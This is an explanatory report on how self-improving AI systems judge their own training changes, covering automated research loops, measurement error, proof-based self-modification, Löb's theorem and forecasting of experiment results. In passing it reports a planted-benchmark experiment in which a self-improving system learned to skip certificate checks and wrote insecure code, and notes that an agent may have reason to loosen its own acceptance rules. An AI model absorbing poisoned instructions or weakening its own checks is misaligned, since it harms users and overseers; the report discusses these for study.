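# Can a machine judge which of its own training changes are better? Self-evaluation, objective benchmarks and their limits

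## What it means for a training change to be better, and how a machine could tell

A language model is a program that predicts text, and training is the process that sets the numbers inside it. Engineers make many choices about training, such as which text to use and how fast to adjust the numbers. Until recently, people proposed changes to these choices and decided which ones to keep. Language models now propose many of the changes, and some research systems also use an automatic test or another model to decide which ones to keep. It is still unclear when those decisions can be trusted.

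A large language model might read the training code of a much smaller one, with about 150 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and suggest three changes. The first keeps the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment, high for longer before lowering it. The second puts more program code and less web text into the training data. The third replaces the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments, with a variant. All three sound sensible, but the large model must pick one to keep.

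The obvious test is to train a model with each change and compare the losses. At each point in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers often convert loss into bits per byte of text to compare models that split text into tokens differently. They compute it on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, because a model can get a low loss on its training text by memorising it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's held-out set is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code.

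Loss is one of several measures. Another is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems that count as solved when the program passes its tests. For qualities that no test can check, such as how good an essay is, researchers often use another language model, called a judge model, as the grader.

A training change has to be tested in the set-up where it will be used, because its record elsewhere is a poor guide. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected results from nine training and inference set-ups. In one of them, a small open-source system called Nanochat, they tested a variant of the Muon optimizer. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other set-ups, and a simple statistical forecast from those cases predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, but Nanochat got worse by 0.036. Nanochat's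 recipe already used Muon, so the change was not equivalent to the similar-sounding ones in the other set-ups.

Learning rates and data choices don't transfer well either. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated trainer that settled on a learning rate twice as high for tasks that mostly require learning a format as for tasks that depend on stored knowledge, such as trivia questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the same system raised its score from 69.6% to 72.6% by discarding a noisy batch of outside data. The best of the three proposals therefore depends on the model, what its training recipe already contains and what people want to use the model for.

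### The loop

A system that improves training automatically runs the same loop many times. A proposer, which is a model or program, suggests a change. An evaluator then judges the candidate, which is the system with that change applied. If the verdict is good enough, the candidate replaces the incumbent, the system in use so far. This replacement is called a promotion. Otherwise the incumbent stays. Either way, the result goes into a record that the proposer reads before it suggests another change.

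In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this loop without anyone choosing proposals or repairing failed trials during the run. Each agent read the record, wrote down a hypothesis, edited the training code and submitted it. A separate program that the agents could not edit ran the trial, measured the score and checked the rules. The record included crashes and near-misses as well as successes, so a later agent could, for example, shrink a model that had scored well but exceeded the size limit.

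Across three tasks the agents submitted 1,197 trials, of which the loop kept 45, or just under 4%. Another 592 ran properly but were no better than what was already there, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. This low success rate seems to extend beyond one experiment. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a study of agents that train language models by themselves, counts 119 uses of annealing (a closing phase of training, usually on selected data, in which the learning rate falls), and only 5 of them brought an improvement.

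### True gain and measured gain

The true gain of a candidate is the difference in expected performance between it and the incumbent over all the tasks that matter, including the ones nobody tested. No one observes that quantity directly. An evaluator supplies the measured gain, which is the difference in score, and the relation between the two is

measured gain = true gain + error.

For scores where lower is better, such as loss or training time, researchers subtract the candidate's score from the incumbent's, so that a positive gain always means an improvement. The equation holds by definition, since the error is whatever is left over. It is still useful, because nearly all the difficulty in judging training changes is in working out where that error comes from and how large it can get.

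Sometimes the error in a measured gain is visible. One task that Ning and colleagues gave their agents was to train an image classifier as fast as possible while keeping its accuracy at 96% or more. The published time for the starting recipe was 27.3 seconds, but the same code took 26.356 seconds under their own protocol. The recipe hadn't changed, so the whole difference of 0.944 seconds is error. The agents' best recipe took 25.1464 seconds, which is 4.59% less than the starting recipe took under the same protocol. Compared with the published time, the improvement would have looked like 7.9%.

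That error came from a mismatch in how two groups measured, so repeating the measurement would never have removed it. Training also produces chance error, because it starts from random numbers and reads its data in a random order. Researchers fix both with a number called a seed, and a new seed gives a slightly different model and a slightly different score. Averaging over several seeds reduces this chance error, but halving it takes four times as many runs. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents improving a small model through five-minute training runs, lists seven improvements, including a "noise-floor recalibration of the starting champion". This appears to be a new measurement of the version the agents started from, with no change to the training.

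Errors do more damage when good proposals are rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 proposals are real improvements, about the share that survived in the loop above. An evaluator that passes 90% of the real ones and wrongly passes 5% of the others will promote 36 good changes and 48 bad ones. It judges almost 95% of the proposals correctly, and still most of its promotions are false promotions, in which the candidate is not truly better. (The numbers are an illustration. Nobody knows the true share, for the reason just given.)

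### Better at what, and at what cost

So far "performance" has stood for a single quantity. In practice it is several, and they move in different directions.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, had agents choose training data for small models over five rounds, with the aim of improving mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming together. After each round the agent saw scores on one set of benchmarks. The researchers hid a second set until the end, which makes the second set an audit, an evaluation that played no part in choosing the changes. (The designers of *RSI-Opt* (2026) took a similar precaution: their agent rewrites the optimizer in the middle of a training run and sees the training losses, but never the final metric.)

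The strongest agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5, worked on Qwen3-4B-Base. At the round with the best visible scores, the hidden programming score had risen from 65.0 to 71.9, but mathematics had fallen from 65.3 to 61.0. Medicine had gained 4.3 points and science 1.4, while finance had not changed. On a second model, Ministral-3-3B, programming rose by 12.6 points and mathematics fell by 4.3.

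Whether the Qwen change is an improvement depends on how much weight each subject gets, which no experiment can determine. If the five subjects count equally, the average gain is about 1.7 points, but if mathematics counts three times, the total is slightly negative and the change should be rejected. A machine can easily do this arithmetic once someone has given it the weights.

The verdict also depends on when the models are measured. After the fifth and last round, the same agent's Qwen models scored 0.7 points below the starting model on the equal-weight average. An evaluator that used the best round would therefore have disagreed with one that used the last round about whether the agent had helped.

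Whether a change is better also depends on the task's resource limits. In another of the tasks that Ning and colleagues set, training time was limited to a set number of minutes. An agent replaced a slow piece of code with a faster one, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text, which raised the benchmark score. If the limit had been on tokens instead, the time saved would not have helped. A third task capped the finished model at 16 megabytes, so a change that improved its predictions but pushed it over the cap counted as a failure.

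Side effects are harder to detect because, by definition, they fall outside what the evaluator scores. In one AutoTrainess run, on a benchmark of open-ended requests, the agent narrowed its data towards rewriting and style. To preserve the model's original writing quality, it then switched to a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A loop that uses only its target score would not check for that kind of risk.

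The usual single measure of whether a model has improved is its loss on held-out text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for using perplexity, another form of loss, as a shared measure of progress. He reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models, with each step bringing abilities that earlier models lacked. In remarks quoted in Mint's *Explained*, he also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task people care about, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the published figures barely change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's progress came mostly from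 work done after the initial training on text. An evaluator that used only perplexity would have rejected most of that work.

### An answer, a model and a procedure

People use the word "evaluation" for three jobs of very different difficulty. Rating an answer means deciding whether it is good, for example whether a program sorts a list correctly. Rating a trained model means estimating how good its answers are on average, which takes many questions but only one model. Rating a training procedure means deciding whether it will produce better models when someone runs it again with another seed, a larger model or different data.

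A training change alters the training procedure, and a single trained model is only one sample of what that procedure can produce. An evaluator could grade all of that model's answers correctly and still misjudge the procedure because the random seed was lucky. Wang, Liu and colleagues account for this by defining a change as leading to a distribution of possible end results, each with its own gain, and a forecaster should aim at the median. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained two of their agent systems with three seeds each but the third only once, so the third system's figures deserve more caution.

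Scale is the worse problem. The five ordinary text-pretraining set-ups that Wang, Liu and colleagues compared used models of 100 to 190 million parameters, and the Muon case shows a change failing to carry over between systems of nearly the same size. To rate a procedure for a large model directly, someone would have to train the large model several times with the change and several times without it. Hardly anyone can afford that for each proposal, so a machine that has to decide will use some substitute:

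- A proof derives from the code and some stated assumptions that the change must help. It would bring the error to zero if the assumptions described the real system.
- A forecast predicts the gain from a description of the change, before anyone trains anything.
- A stand-in is a cheaper test in place of the real one, such as a partial run, a small model or a simulation.
- A benchmark scores the trained candidate on fixed tasks.
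- An opinion is a judge model's answer to the question of which system, or which output, is better.

Real systems combine these methods. A loop may use forecasts to choose which candidates to train, train them at small scale, and then use benchmark scores to decide which to promote. Each stage adds its own error.

### Cheap proposals and expensive runs

A language model can write a plausible training change in minutes, but testing it can take many hours of computing. The 2,653 experiments that Wang, Liu and colleagues gathered took 171,862 hours on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or about 65 chip-hours each. The 149 experiments on training a 7-billion-parameter model to program by trial and error averaged more than 400 chip-hours. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) says that agents can already implement and run complicated experiments but struggle to pick out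 the changes that bring a meaningful improvement.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that the number of candidate changes is growing. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate for launching training runs was 35%. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise since March may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Infobae also reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but said they had worked out some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with the company's coding agent.

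Anthropic says that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that development there runs about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

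At the largest laboratories, people still decide which training changes to promote. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people judge "which ideas and results to pursue" and decide what to scale up. In August they ran more experiments per person than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, and a person or a machine has to judge whether each finished experiment worked.

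## Proving in advance that a change is an improvement

Only a proof could eliminate error in judging whether a change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems also limit what such a machine can do.

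### The Gödel machine

The machine runs two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms (statements taken as given) about the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and the laws of probability. Another axiom defines the utility function, the quantity to maximise. In the standard version, utility is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life, minus a penalty for computation, including the proof search.

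The proof searcher generates possible rewrites along with attempted proofs about them. It stops when it has proved a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the code alone and searching on.

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of that inequality includes the value of continuing to search as well as that of the current code. The chance that the search might find a better rewrite later therefore counts against switching now. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which follows almost directly, states that any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

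He calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but it is the best choice only relative to this proof searcher and these resources, and a better rewrite with no findable proof doesn't count. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. For the proof's conclusion to hold in the real world, the axioms have to be true as well. A machine with the axiom that next year's data will resemble this year's could prove that a rewrite is useful and be wrong. Someone still has to write down the utility function, including how much weight mathematics gets relative to programming.

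The search for a proof can also be very slow. The initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. Schmidhuber shows that this is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If the successful program has 30 instructions, drawn from a set of 10, the factor is 10^30. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 30,000 years for every step of that program. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can replace the searcher too, once it has proved that switching to a faster one is worthwhile. Some proofs should also be short. To show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile, for instance, the machine only has to prove that making the change has a higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility.

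### Rice's theorem and the perfect evaluator

Even with unlimited time, no machine could judge every possible proposal. The argument rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953:

1. Some properties of a program depend only on which outputs it gives for which inputs, and not on how its code is written.
2. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. (This is Rice's theorem.)
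3. "Gives better answers than the incumbent" is a property of this kind, as long as at least one program does better and at least one does not.
4. So no algorithm can decide for every candidate whether it is an improvement.

No algorithm can correctly judge every possible change to a system. Suppose a candidate first runs some program Q, discards the result, and then answers exactly as a system known to be better than the current one would. The candidate is an improvement if Q finishes, but it never answers anything if Q runs forever. A perfect evaluator could therefore tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, derive the same kind of result for programs that modify themselves.

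The conclusion is correct but weaker than it looks. It rules out a machine that judges every modification correctly, but it doesn't identify any particular modification that a machine must misjudge. The theorem doesn't apply to an evaluator that may answer "not proved", such as a Gödel machine. A Gödel machine changes its code only when it finds a proof that the change is an improvement, so it misses some real improvements but, provided its axioms are true, never accepts a change that isn't one.

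The constructed case also needs a candidate with unlimited time. Schmidhuber points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. Ning and colleagues gave each trial in their experiments a time limit, so the program running the trials could wait to see whether one finished. It is harder to tell whether a trial's score would carry over to other tasks, but Rice's theorem isn't the reason.

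This suggests a simple policy of requiring a proof with every modification and accepting the loss of some good ones that have no proof. One participant in an online debate proposed this. The reply, in *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, was that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of self-improving AI, starts its work from this policy. MIRI's researchers had found a different difficulty.

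### Löb's theorem and the successor that also uses proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 blocks the most straightforward way to formalize this.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Suppose such a system can prove "if this system contains a proof of S, then S is true". Then it can also prove S. This means the system can prove that its proofs of S are reliable only if it can prove S itself. For example, if a system can prove that it will never prove "0 = 1", then it can also prove "0 = 1", so it is inconsistent.

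Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show what this does to an agent much like a Gödel machine. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes an alternative only if it comes with a valid proof, in a formal system T, that it is at least as good as the default. In their example, the component suggests replacing the agent with a successor that has a better suggesting component and follows the same rule with the same T.

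1. The agent may adopt the successor only if T proves that the successor's choices will be at least as good as its default.
2. The agent cannot work out those choices in advance. It can establish only that each choice will either be the default or come with a proof in T.
3. To get from "T will contain a proof that this choice is good" to "this choice will be good", the agent needs T to prove that its own proofs on the subject are reliable.
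4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst action available.

So the agent must reject a successor that its designers would accept at once on the same argument that persuaded them to build the agent. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, since it covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. But Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine that will keep choosing its later actions by proof will find its target theorem very hard to prove.

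The argument depends heavily on the second step. The obstacle arises when the candidate will make decisions the agent can't foresee, not when the agent can derive the candidate's behaviour directly from its code. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), address the general problem of how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions, even when those versions are far more intelligent. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. People manage this kind of reasoning informally. *Vingean reflection*, an explanatory page on the subject, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov. They trusted it because they understood how it searched for moves.

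Adding an axiom to T that T's own proofs are reliable would make T inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent whose goal is that someone presses a button, at any time. It can press now or wait, and if it waits it will face the same choice at the next step. With the new axiom, it can reason that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning works at every step, and the agent never presses the button. The obstacle that blocks good successors also prevents this mistake, because without the axiom the agent cannot justify waiting and so presses the button.

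Two constructions partly avoid this problem. The first is a ladder of systems, in which T0 is the standard axioms of set theory and each system above it adds an axiom that the one below is reliable. An agent using T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but each successor has a weaker system than the last, and after seven rewrites the agent reaches the bottom. A better construction has an infinite sequence in which each system can prove that the next one up is reliable, so the rewriting need never stop. This reliability covers only certain statements, roughly those claiming that some checkable condition holds at every moment, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total future reward can take this form, if later rewards count for less and a computer can calculate them all.

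The other way is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch results in which agents that maximise expected utility approve similar successors. According to Fallenstein and Soares, however, an earlier probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the obstacle had the button problem in almost the same form.

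### A proved gain can still be the wrong gain

Even if an agent could prove that a change raises its utility, the change could still ruin its ability to learn, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their agent edits itself only when it has a formal proof that the edit raises utility immediately. But it calculates that utility from finite evidence, such as its fit to the examples it has seen, so it can get worse on new examples even when the proof is valid.

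Their example is a learner that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial (a sum of powers of x with adjustable weights). Raising the highest power never worsens the best possible fit to the data, so the learner may keep raising it. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the learner has found a pattern.

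The general result uses VC dimension, a measure of flexibility defined as the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For this learner, it is the degree plus one. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the learner will probably come close to the best predictor in its family, whatever the source of the data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that self-modification preserves this guarantee if and only if everything the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting edits, taken together, has a VC dimension below some fixed limit.

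The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, that the validation examples are independent of the training examples, and that the loss is bounded. The analysis covers one type of edit at a time and counts examples, not computing time. Two of the three training changes at the start of this report, a new learning-rate schedule and a new optimizer, alter how the learner searches its family of predictors but not the family itself. The third, putting more program code into the training data, breaks the assumption of a single source, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

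The paper also offers a remedy, the Two-Gate rule. Before seeing the validation examples, the designers fix a large family of predictors with a capped VC dimension K. The agent may then accept an edit only if the new predictors stay inside that family and the validation error falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which any measured error in the family is likely to be off, and τ is the real gain the designers require. The threshold includes 2ε because the current predictor's measured error could be too high by ε and the candidate's too low by ε. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many edits the agent can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best reachable error is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 edits.

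This is close to what a proof was meant to provide, but it requires many validation examples. The size of ε is roughly the square root of the ratio of K to the number of validation examples. If K is 100, reducing ε to one percentage point takes about a million examples, ignoring a constant factor. For common kinds of neural network, VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 150 million parameters would need more than a trillion examples.

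Large models plainly do learn, even without this guarantee. The guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, including extremely difficult ones, and real text is much easier to learn from. A change that crosses the boundary loses the guarantee, but that doesn't show the change is bad.

The rule also works only if the agent can't alter it. An agent that gains utility from looser rules has a reason to loosen them, so Wang, Dorchen and Jin require that the rule be fixed, enforced from outside or protected by a further rule. They don't claim to have solved the regress that a further rule creates. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies their result to human correction of AI systems: if an agent can enlarge its own family without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new cases.

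### Why working systems test instead

To prove that a higher learning rate helps a language model, a machine would need axioms about the text it trains on and the tasks its users will bring, and a theory connecting both to the training process. Nobody has such a theory. Ten years after the Gödel machine, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, concluded in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) that designers can expect a best effort from physical systems but not optimal behaviour, because these systems have limited computing power, memory and time, and know only part of their environment. The group's system learned from experience, but its designers prevented it from rewriting the part that managed its motivations.

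Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, depends on external benchmarks.

Schmidhuber's design allows testing. His machine may enter the observed contents of its own memory as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. It could therefore train a candidate and record the score as a fact, but it would still have to prove from its axioms that this score implies a higher expected utility. Working systems skip this proof and promote candidates based on their scores, although some promotion rules provide statistical guarantees that partly replace it.

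A test examines one version on one set of tasks, so it gives no assurance about the later modifications that a rewrite will lead to, all of which a proof of the target theorem takes into account. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that could edit both its working agent and its own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in the system's benchmark that used self-signed security certificates. The system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

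Proof may still have a narrower use. Nada Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth once again requiring self-modifications to carry proofs, so that chosen properties of a system hold however it rewrites itself. This approach suits properties of code better than gains from training. When one of Ning and colleagues' agents replaced a slow piece of training code with a faster one, a proof could in principle have shown that both versions compute the same thing, but not that the extra text the model trained on in the time saved would raise its score.

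## Forecasting which change will work from its description

Forecasting is cheap because the forecaster only has to read a description of the change and of the system it would apply to, though a forecast lacks the certainty of a proof. Wang, Liu and colleagues paid about $6.30 for a language model to forecast 16 changes, roughly 5% of what a typical experiment in their collection cost.

The forecaster may have to predict a change's gain as a number, or only say which of two changes will do better. Choosing between two changes sounds easier, but it can't reveal that both would make the system worse.

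To score a set of predicted gains, researchers often use the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. They rank n candidates by predicted gain and again by measured gain, and take the difference d between each candidate's two positions. If there are no ties,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n³ − n).

The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

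When a loop can do only a few runs, including the best candidate among them matters more than getting the whole ranking right. Regret measures this as the gain of the best candidate minus the gain of the best one the forecaster selected. Ranking accuracy and regret can give very different results, as an invented example with five changes shows.

| Change | Measured gain | Position in forecast X | Position in forecast Y |
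|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.030 | 3 | 1 |
| B | +0.004 | 1 | 5 |
| C | +0.002 | 2 | 3 |
| D | −0.001 | 4 | 4 |
| E | −0.006 | 5 | 2 |

Forecast X has a Spearman correlation of 0.7, and forecast Y only 0.1. But if there is money for two runs, someone following X will run B and C, miss A, and have a regret of 0.026, while someone following Y will run A and E and have a regret of zero.

### Picking the better of two research ideas

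Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used the second form of the task. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which one had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They had first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 past pairs and connected it to a search tool for earlier papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

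Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The fine-tuned system scored 77%. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as badly, even with the search tool. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which may be slightly harsh. Guessing separately for each order would be right both times in only 25% of pairs, and a guesser would score 50% only by keeping the same guess when the order was reversed.

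They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs from their field. The majority verdict was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right for 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the human score to 27, two pairs below the system's.

The hardest test used 33 pairs from unpublished research. Experts had spent about 103 hours implementing each new idea, and the system had to predict whether it beat the existing method. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

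There are several possible reasons for the drop from 77%. The sample was small, and all the new ideas were ways of prompting a model, a narrower range than in the main test. Published pairs may also contain clues to the winner, because a paper usually compares its own new method with older ones and the new method usually wins. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy barely depended on which idea was newer. They also tested 289 other superficial differences suggested by a language model, such as how specialised an idea was. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when such a difference pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't. So superficial clues probably helped, but the system had other information too.

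A much smaller model can learn the same kind of task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained models with 8 billion parameters. Each question concerned one benchmark instead of a majority of several. Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 20% to 25% before fine-tuning, about what separate coin tosses would give under the two-order rule, and 77.1% afterward. GPT-5, with no extra training, scored 61.1%.

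The main test did not require the small model to predict later research, because the training and test pairs covered the same years. The model's advantage did not carry over to other fields. On 705 newer pairs from outside language processing, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 46%. That version also scored 67.5% on a set of pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied, well above GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning but below the 77% they reported for their own system.

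Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its forecasts, so they rewarded it for right answers and for laying out its reasoning. One version stopped giving reasons, and when they penalised short answers it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another tended to give shallow reasons, for example that an idea was "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates. That version's forecasts were still right about 71% of the time, so a forecaster's accuracy doesn't show that its stated reasons are sound. Both groups suggest using forecasters like these to reward models that propose ideas, which would give those models an incentive to write whatever the forecaster rates highly.

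### Forecasting from records of earlier experiments

In a training loop, the question is usually how a specific edit will affect a specific recipe, which is narrower than comparing two published methods that may differ in almost everything. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested language models on this narrower question, and call a model used in this way a research world model. The model receives a description of the set-up, the exact change to the code or settings and, in some tests, records of earlier experiments with their measured gains. It then gives a single number, its median estimate of the gain. The researchers do not fine-tune the model, because they put the records directly in the prompt.

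Five of the nine set-ups behind the 2,653 records train small text models from scratch. The other four cover a diffusion model (which fills in text in several passes instead of strictly left to right), mathematics training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, programming training for a 7-billion-parameter model, and how fast a finished model runs.

In five of the nine set-ups, the researchers held back some experiments and had Claude Opus 5 forecast their results. Its forecasts had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.506 without records and 0.774 with records from the same set-up. The researchers also gave those records to a much simpler method, nearest neighbours, which predicts the median gain of the past changes most similar to the new one.

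| Set-up | Records supplied | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, 100 million parameters | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Programming training | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Running speed | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

In four of the five, the simple statistical method with records of past experiments ranked the changes better than Opus 5 did without them. Opus 5 with the records beat both in all five. Records of past experiments, including the failures, are therefore valuable even without a language model, and a language model can get more out of them.

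The choice of language model mattered less than the records. On the 100-million-parameter text model, the correlations of 13 forecasters ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst forecaster with records beat the best one without them. Letting Opus 5 reason for longer only raised its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.89.

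All of those comparisons come from one set-up, and longer reasoning may help more elsewhere. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five models without records on 288 changes to programs for Kaggle competitions (public data analysis contests). The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 35% of the variance at the lowest reasoning setting and 49% at the highest.

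Records from other set-ups also helped, though less. For each of the five small text models, Wang, Liu and colleagues supplied 244 records from the other four and asked for forecasts of 71 changes. The mean correlation rose from 0.628 without records to 0.729 with them, and the improvement was clearly larger than chance in three of the five set-ups. The nearest-neighbour method reached only 0.36, because a change that resembles a past success may have a different effect in another set-up.

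For example, nearest neighbours wrongly forecast a 0.018 gain for the Muon variant that failed on Nanochat. Opus 5 predicted that the variant would worsen the result by 0.035 bits per byte, and the run showed a worsening of 0.036. Opus 5 had no records, only its knowledge of optimizers from training and the description of Nanochat, which showed that Muon was already in the recipe. The case is therefore evidence that a forecaster should read the target's recipe, but it doesn't show how much records help.

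The forecast was also unusually lucky. It missed the result by 0.001, while Opus 5's average error on Nanochat without records was 0.028. Three runs of the unchanged Nanochat recipe with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.006, so repeating the experiment would probably have changed the result by more than 0.001.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then tested whether better forecasts lead to better discoveries. They replayed eight rounds of research on the 100-million-parameter model, using results they already had. In each round, 16 new candidates arrived, and the forecaster selected three and learned from their results. Averaged over five replays, a forecaster that started with 244 records from the same set-up ended with a best gain 15.8% higher than one that started with none. Starting with records from other set-ups raised the best gain by 11.6%.

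The 15.8% doesn't count the runs needed to produce the starting records. Those took ten times as many runs as the search itself, which would have been enough to try all 128 candidates in a replay. The improvement is a saving for a laboratory that already has such an archive, but it doesn't justify building one for a single search. The 11.6% is more useful in practice, because the records behind it could come from earlier projects.

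### Finding the rare large win

A forecaster can rank changes well overall and still miss the best one. When the forecaster had to pick 3 of 16 candidates, records from the same set-up reduced its regret by 58% on average, and records from other set-ups reduced it by 52%. On running speed, however, Opus 5 with records ranked the full list better than nearest neighbours did (a correlation of 0.88 against 0.62) but was worse at finding the top candidates (a regret of 2.5 tokens per second against 1.6).

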